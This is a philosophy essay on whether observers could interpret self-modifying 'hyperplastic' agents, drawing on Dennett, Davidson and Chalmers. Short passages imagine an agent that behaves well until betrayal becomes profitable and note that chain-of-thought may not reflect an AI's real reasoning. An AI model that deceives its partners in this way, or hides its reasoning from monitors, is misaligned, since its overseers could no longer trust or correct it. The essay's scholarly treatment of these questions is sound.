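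## Whether outside interpreters face the same limit

A friend who had agreed to sail round the world with the agent would also want to know whether, next month, it will still want to go. She can't settle this by making up her mind, because the desire isn't hers. But she can watch what the agent does and talk to it, and she doesn't have to begin by studying its circuits.

Roden thinks she would do no better than the agent. In his chapter on Brandom he writes that the limit on interpreting oneself "would equally apply to hetero-interpretation", meaning the interpretation of others. His writings suggest three reasons for this, although he gives each of them only a sentence or so:

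- Outsiders lack the same generalisations that the agent lacks.
- The principle of charity uses the terms of folk psychology, so it fails wherever they fail.
- Hyperplastic agents would have no use for the intentional idiom, so there would be nothing in their lives for it to fit.

### What an outsider needs to know

The agent wanted to infer the psychological result of an edit from its physical description. An interpreter usually has a different task. The visitor who worked out that "tashu" meant rain knew nothing about the woman's brain, so a law connecting brain states with beliefs would not have helped him.

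In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) proposes that an outside interpreter taking the intentional stance credit a system with believing every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a hyperplastic agent is standing in a downpour and needs to stay dry, the interpreter can credit it with the belief that it's raining, however it has changed its own structure.

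Davidson's view of meaning also helps the visitor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Quine disagreed about which causes fix what a speaker means. Quine thought it was the stimulation of the speaker's senses, while Davidson pointed to objects and events that speaker and interpreter share. On Davidson's view, an agent that replaced its eyes with radar and still said "tashu" whenever it rained would give the visitor much the same evidence as before.

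Interpreters rely on some physical assumptions, however. Dennett remarks that nobody readily believes a man who says he didn't know the gun was loaded if he was present, sighted and awake when somebody loaded it. Being sighted and awake are conditions of the body. An agent that said the same thing might be telling the truth if it had switched off its vision or deleted the last hour from its memory. The interpreter therefore has to find out what the agent can currently perceive and remember. A few simple tests are often enough, and they require much less knowledge than working out what each of the agent's physical states means.

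The missing generalisations matter more when an outside interpreter wants to predict what the agent will think after its next edit. She may be worse off than the agent, which knows what edits it is planning and can postpone them. But she also has an advantage, because an edit to the agent's idea of resentment does not change hers.

So the lack of generalisations limits how well an outsider can predict the agent across edits, but it gives no reason to think that she couldn't understand the agent between edits.

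### Charity and the terms it uses

Roden says that humans could not radically interpret hyperplastic agents because the principle of charity is "framed in folk psychological terms". It is, but the interpreter supplies those terms. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) quotes a passage in which Davidson compares ascribing attitudes to measuring temperature. The same temperature can be recorded as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and one person's sentences can likewise record another's thoughts in more than one way. A lake's temperature can be measured in Fahrenheit even though the lake has no use for the scale, and by the same comparison, an agent could be described in terms of belief and desire even if it had no use for those concepts.

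The terms "belief" and "desire" would be a problem only if the agent were less consistent or less well informed than the principle of charity assumes. Some edits might make it so. Dennett asks how anyone could draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. Similarly, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. The same could be true of an agent halfway through rebuilding itself.

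The agent could hardly stay in that condition, though. To choose edits that it will survive, it must be right about many things, such as where its energy comes from and which parts it can't do without. Roden can object that the states that track these things needn't be beliefs. But an interpreter who treats them as beliefs will correctly predict that the agent won't cut its own power supply.

The agent's complexity may also make the interpreter's task easier. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody connected it differently, so its internal states are barely about heat. He then imagines adding an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer readings that fit the whole system, until in practice only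 one remains. A hyperplastic agent with many senses and projects would rule out alternative readings in the same way. It could replace all its connections to the world, but the new ones would still have to work in that world, and an observer could use them as evidence too.

### Frogs, chess programs and Martians

The weakest reason to think outside interpreters face the same limit is that talk of belief and desire couldn't describe agents that have no use for it. Roden allows that people can properly understand fly-catching frogs from the intentional stance, though frogs don't describe themselves as wanting flies. Dennett describes a chess computer that won't take a knight if it knows it would then lose a rook, and a clam that keeps its shell closed when it believes there is danger nearby. Neither has any use for talk of belief and desire, but people can use it to beat the computer or study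 the clam.

Brandom's point that a frog has beliefs only for an observer wouldn't help Roden here, because Roden's conclusion is about whether attributing beliefs is useful. Attributing a belief to a frog is useful if it correctly predicts the frog's next jump.

But if this standard is too low, everything meets it. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He doesn't count the lectern as a believer because describing it this way doesn't help anyone predict anything they couldn't already predict. Attributing beliefs and desires to a hyperplastic agent would have to let observers predict things they could not easily have predicted otherwise.

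The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians so clever that they could predict everything humans do by calculating the movements of particles. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to humans than an engineer needs to ascribe them to a thermostat. If belief is whatever makes useful prediction possible, humans would seem to have beliefs only for observers less clever than the Martians.

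Dennett answers that the Martians could predict every movement accurately and still miss a real pattern. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians can't see what all these movements have in common, they have missed the pattern.

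In another of Dennett's examples, a human and a Martian hear Mrs Gardner answer a telephone call from her husband. He is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. To him, the human's success looks like magic. A member of Dennett's audience objected that the Martian could also have calculated that the human would make this prediction. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian still couldn't explain how the human got the right answer while knowing so little about the traffic.

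The story suggests why an observer might still be able to predict an agent after it changes physically. If the stockbroker had rebuilt his arm, his voice and half his brain since his last order, the Martians would have to redo their calculations, but the market would respond as before. An observer who predicted him from what he wanted to buy might never know that he had changed. However, that observer can predict him only if he still wants shares, while the Martians can predict him whatever he wants.

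Dennett also claims that the Martians must at least see *themselves* as having beliefs and desires, because they observe, predict and communicate. He can't see why anyone would call entities intelligent if they did none of these things. Hyperplastic agents make plans and forecast the physical results of their edits, so he would presumably reverse Roden's conclusion and say that they must see themselves this way too. The claim seems plausible for agents that want to learn from one another, since each would have to treat the other's signals as true or false. It's less clear for a solitary agent that only plans its own edits, and Dennett says little in the claim's defence.

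A better version of the argument about use starts from McGeer's view that people are easy to interpret partly because they hold one another to what they say they believe and want. Agents without this practice might fit talk of belief and desire only roughly, as frogs do. An observer could say that such an agent was after copper, but might have no grounds for saying whether it wanted copper as such or the reddish metal in the warehouse.

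### When a pattern is real

Dennett's later paper is about how rough a fit can be before it stops counting. He printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. All six came from the same simple design, in which every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, making five black squares with gaps between them. He then added different amounts of noise. With 1 per cent noise the squares are almost perfect, with 25 per cent they are still easy to see, and with 50 per cent only random dots are visible.

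He proposes a test for whether the pattern is real. Someone could always transmit a rectangle by giving the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. The dots contain a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

The savings can be small. If noise at a rate *p* reverses each dot with probability *p*, information theory gives the shortest description, on average, as about

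900 × [ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) ] bits,

plus a few more to describe the squares. For the noise rates in Dennett's rectangles, this gives the following results.

| Noise | Shortest description | Dots that someone would guess correctly from the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 73 bits | 99% |
| 10% | About 420 bits | 90% |
| 25% | About 730 bits | 75% |
| 33% | About 820 bits | 67% |
| 50% | About 900 bits | 50% |

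Dennett's sample description, which names the squares and then lists the exceptions by number, would fail his test at 25 per cent noise. Numbering a dot takes about 10 bits, so 225 exceptions would need about 2,250 bits. The pattern passes the test only because a more compact code can describe it.

The table shows that a pattern can be very useful for prediction even when it saves little space. At 33 per cent noise, the pattern shortens the description by less than a tenth, but someone using it to bet on the colour of each dot would still win two bets out of three. Dennett imagines two such gamblers, Jones and Brown. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to lose fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he loses less often but has to work much harder. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one has found a real pattern.

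*Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons 2019) points out that the comparison with beliefs works only if "noise" means something like the hiss on a sound recording, which was there from the beginning. Dennett's program started with perfect squares and then added noise to them, but nobody starts with perfectly tidy beliefs. Brons's example is Hanako, who believes that John drives a Toyota. Her belief is mixed up with everything else she knows about John, and "John drives a green Toyota" may describe it just as well.

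By this standard, a hyperplastic agent could therefore have attitudes even if it departed quite often from any interpretation of them. Its observers could also use less detailed descriptions. If an edit removed its memory of the car's colour, "it believes John drives a green Toyota" would become false, but "it believes John drives a Toyota" would still be true.

But a pattern could pass Dennett's test even if observers couldn't use it, because a short description of the agent's behaviour might exist that nobody could find before the agent changed again. Roden's claim is about what people could use, so an observer also needs enough time to find the description.

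### Revising a reading from one sentence to the next

An outside interpreter might need less time than it seems, because people sometimes change their reading of a speaker within a single sentence. Davidson's "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) takes its title from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who uses this phrase when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her hearers understand her, although nobody has taught them this use of "derangement" or "epitaphs".

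Davidson describes the hearer as having two theories of what the speaker means. His *prior theory* is how he is prepared to interpret her before she speaks, and his *passing theory* is how he interprets her on this occasion. Suppose she says "epitaphs" when she means "epithets". He expects the word to mean inscriptions on tombs, sees that this makes no sense, and adopts a passing theory on which it means epithets. He may need a different one for her next sentence. Davidson argues that communication requires speaker and hearer to share only the passing theory, and that no set of rules leads to it. He concludes that there is no such thing as a language, if that means a system of shared conventions that people learn in advance and then apply.

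In the chapter on Brandom, Roden cites this essay only for the idea that meanings vary from speaker to speaker. But the essay also counts against his argument, because it implies that an interpreter doesn't need reliable generalisations about how a particular speaker uses words. If an agent swapped the meanings of "red" and "green" every morning, someone who saw it point to a red cup and ask for the green one would probably understand after one or two requests.

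Mrs Malaprop's hearers, however, rely on much that stays the same. Most of her words have their usual meanings, she obviously wants to sound learned, and she is talking about a subject they recognise. The observer of the cups also has to assume that the agent wants the cup it is pointing at. If the agent had changed its words, desires, eyesight and gestures since yesterday, "pass me the green cup" could mean almost anything. People can work out one of these from a single remark if they assume the others are unchanged, but they can't work out all of them at once.

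Davidson's speakers also want to be understood. He discusses Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". Davidson thinks Humpty Dumpty couldn't have meant this, because he knew Alice had no way of working it out. A speaker has to give hearers a reasonable chance of understanding. A hyperplastic agent that wanted to be understood could give people that chance by warning them about its edits or changing only a few words at a time. An agent that didn't care whether anyone understood it would leave them with much less evidence.

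### How fast an agent can change and still be understood

People could never learn to read a colleague who redesigned herself every night, but they could learn to read an agent that changed slowly enough. Suppose an observer has to see an agent act 100 times before she can form a useful reading of its attitudes, and the agent completely changes the structure behind those attitudes at regular intervals. If it does so every 1,000 acts, she can learn from the first 100 and use her reading for the other 900. She can't form a useful reading if it does so every 50 acts, because the structure changes before she has seen enough.

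| Acts between changes | Acts for which she has a reading | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

Every agent in the table could be hyperplastic, so we can't tell whether people could interpret an agent just from knowing that it is hyperplastic. They might be able to interpret one such agent nearly all the time and another not at all.

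The result for rapid changes also depends on the changes being regular and complete. If each act had an independent one-in-50 chance of being followed by a change, the gaps would still average about 50 acts, but some would be much longer, and the observer would have a reading about 13 per cent of the time. If each change affected only a tenth of the agent's attitudes, the observer might need only ten acts to catch up. Even with a change every 50 acts, her reading would be fully up to date 80 per cent of the time and mostly right otherwise. This assumes that she can repair one part of her reading without reconsidering the rest, which the holism of belief makes harder.

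She would also have to notice that the agent had changed. If she had to see 20 acts before realising that her old reading no longer worked, she would be confidently wrong until then, which could be worse than having no reading.

The figure of 100 would vary with the interpreter's access to the agent and how much confidence she wants. It would be lower if she could question the agent than if she could only watch, and lower still if she could calculate how the new design would behave in thousands of situations. Dennett borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who observed that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two completely unrelated solutions. Similarly, several readings of an agent might fit its first few acts, with only one left after a few hundred. An agent that changed more and more often would therefore become ambiguous for much of the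 time before it became unreadable.

Ambiguity can matter a lot in particular cases. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones read a woman called Ella differently but predict her equally well over many years. Brown's reading implies that she will decide to kill herself, while Jones's implies that she won't. Dennett says that even if she does, this need not show that Brown understood her better, because each reading sometimes fails and this may be one of Jones's failures. If an agent changed every few hundred acts, observers might often disagree in this way about something important, and they would have no long record to help them choose between their readings.

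*Radically* uninterpretable agents would be those that changed too fast for any interpreter. It's doubtful that such agents would have any attitudes for an interpreter to miss. Wanting to sail round the world involves saving money, learning to navigate and finding a boat, and a state that lasted two seconds couldn't lead to any of this. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note from McCarthy's files, suggests that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that people wrongly discredit them by demanding that they apply to every possible state of the world. On this view, if "believes" didn't apply to these agents, that would be no more surprising than "north" not applying at the North Pole.

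Roden's agents can't change everything this fast, though. An agent has to keep an Agenda long enough to choose an edit, carry it out and see that it worked. So the Agenda would be the most stable thing about the agent, and the best place for an interpreter to start.

### Edits that might happen

An agent that seldom changes itself could still do so at any moment. Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show how people can rely on patterns that something might destroy. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays the same, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. This rule produces shapes such as the glider, a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. In principle, someone could build a computer from such shapes and program it to play chess, although it would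 need about ten trillion cells.

Someone who knew what the computer was for could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett accepts that this prediction is risky, because stray debris could drift in and wreck the machine, but it is still an excellent bet unless there is a lot of debris around.

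An observer can likewise estimate the chance of an edit from how often edits have happened. If an agent has acted 10,000 times without losing its interest in boats, the observer has some reason to put the chance that it will lose that interest before its next act at about one in 10,000.

Unlike debris, an agent might choose when to change itself. It could keep its word for years and then delete its concern for a partner on the day betrayal became profitable, so its record under ordinary conditions would be a poor guide to what it would do then. Rohin Shah raises a similar point about AI systems in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, by the pseudonymous writer jbkjr (2021). He asks why a system whose behaviour has fitted a description in terms of goals should continue to fit it in circumstances nobody has observed. jbkjr replies that the description should be able to cover new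 circumstances, but agrees that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside.

The possibility of an edit therefore matters most when the agent has a reason to make it. The observer can often tell when it does by asking what the agent currently wants, so she would still be attributing beliefs and desires to predict when such attributions might stop working. This wouldn't help her with edits whose psychological effects the agent didn't foresee.

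### Reading an agent from the inside

Observers who can examine an agent's internal workings might not have to wait for it to act. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to interpret the mechanisms and behaviour of AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A central challenge he proposes is *thought logging*, or building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time.

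Such a log would give the friend what she needed before booking her passage, even if it were only usually right. But each of the methods Chalmers considers would have difficulty with an agent that kept changing itself.

*Probing* trains a simple program to recognise, from a system's internal activity, whether the system is representing a particular thing. The program learns from examples taken from the system at the time of training. After an edit, the same activity might mean something else, as in Roden's comparison with homonyms, and the probe would keep giving answers with no sign that they were wrong. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers would have to check after each edit whether the features still stood for the same things. Even then, finding features for Lima and for capital cities is not enough to identify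 the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru.

Another method is to read a system's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This could still work after large changes to the agent's structure, as long as the agent kept writing in a language people could read. But the written reasoning might not be what led the agent to act, and an edit could make the mismatch worse.

Chalmers also considers philosophical theories of what makes an internal state mean one thing rather than another. A theory that applied to every possible design would work best for interpreting a hyperplastic agent, because nobody would need to recalibrate it after an edit. No such theory is generally accepted, and Davidson would doubt that one could be exact.

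Anyone who wanted to log a self-altering agent's thoughts would therefore need access to it after each edit and enough time to recalibrate before the next. The numbers in the invented example apply here too, with test inputs in place of observed acts. If the agent let researchers pause a copy of it, they could run thousands of tests between one act and the next. A record of what the agent had changed would also help, because they could concentrate on those parts. They might get none of this without the agent's cooperation.

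Researchers would also need a way to compare log entries, since an edit could change what the agent counted as help while the word in the log stayed the same. They could check by looking at what the agent now did to help, but they would then be interpreting its behaviour again.

Dennett thinks that outside interpreters would always have to come back to behaviour. In his view, people first find that they can predict something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and only then look for the internal states that represent them. A state counts as a representation because of its role in guiding that behaviour. If he is right, internal evidence can help interpreters reach an interpretation faster and extend it to new circumstances, but it can't provide one for an agent whose actual and possible behaviour fits no pattern of belief and desire.

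### What another idiom would have to do

Roden allows that people, and hyperplastic agents themselves, might understand such agents in terms other than belief and desire. He doesn't describe those terms, but his argument and Dennett's suggest some things they would have to do.

A replacement for belief-desire interpretation would have to be much shorter than a complete physical description. Dennett makes this point about the neuroscience that Churchland hopes will replace folk psychology. A more detailed science is bound to predict some things that folk psychology gets wrong, but if it's hardly simpler than listing what every cell does, few people will find it worth using. The Martians' physics would work on any hyperplastic agent, but only the Martians could do the calculations.

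A replacement for talk of belief and desire would also have to keep working when the agent changed its design, which rules out some obvious candidates. People often predict a machine's behavior from what it was designed to do, as they predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett calls this the *design stance*. It depends on knowing the current design, so if an agent rebuilt itself every night, these predictions would usually fail sooner than predictions based on its beliefs and desires. "It wants to stay dry" can remain true through changes that make every wiring diagram out of date. A more detailed vocabulary therefore seems to be a step in the wrong direction, and a successful replacement would probably have to be at least as abstract as talk of belief and desire.

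A computational description might still help the agent plan its edits, but others don't have to describe it that way to understand it. Similarly, a surgeon thinks about tissue when she operates on a patient and about his hopes and fears when she talks to him.

Observers could describe an agent by what it preserves through its changes. They might find that one hyperplastic agent always kept a reserve of energy, a spare copy of its editing tools and a certain distance from its rivals, whatever else it altered. They could predict a good deal from this. But if they also found that it adjusted its behaviour to new information about its rivals, and took different routes to the same result when blocked, they would be describing something that worked very much like belief and desire. Roden would have to show that this kind of description differed from talk of beliefs and desires in more than wording.

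If the agent did none of these things, describing it in terms of belief and desire would be more like forecasting the weather. Observers might learn to predict when the agent was likely to draw more power or move to another site, and such forecasts could be useful. But people also use talk of belief and desire to make requests, object and reach agreements, and the friend who wanted to know about the voyage could not do any of these with a forecast.
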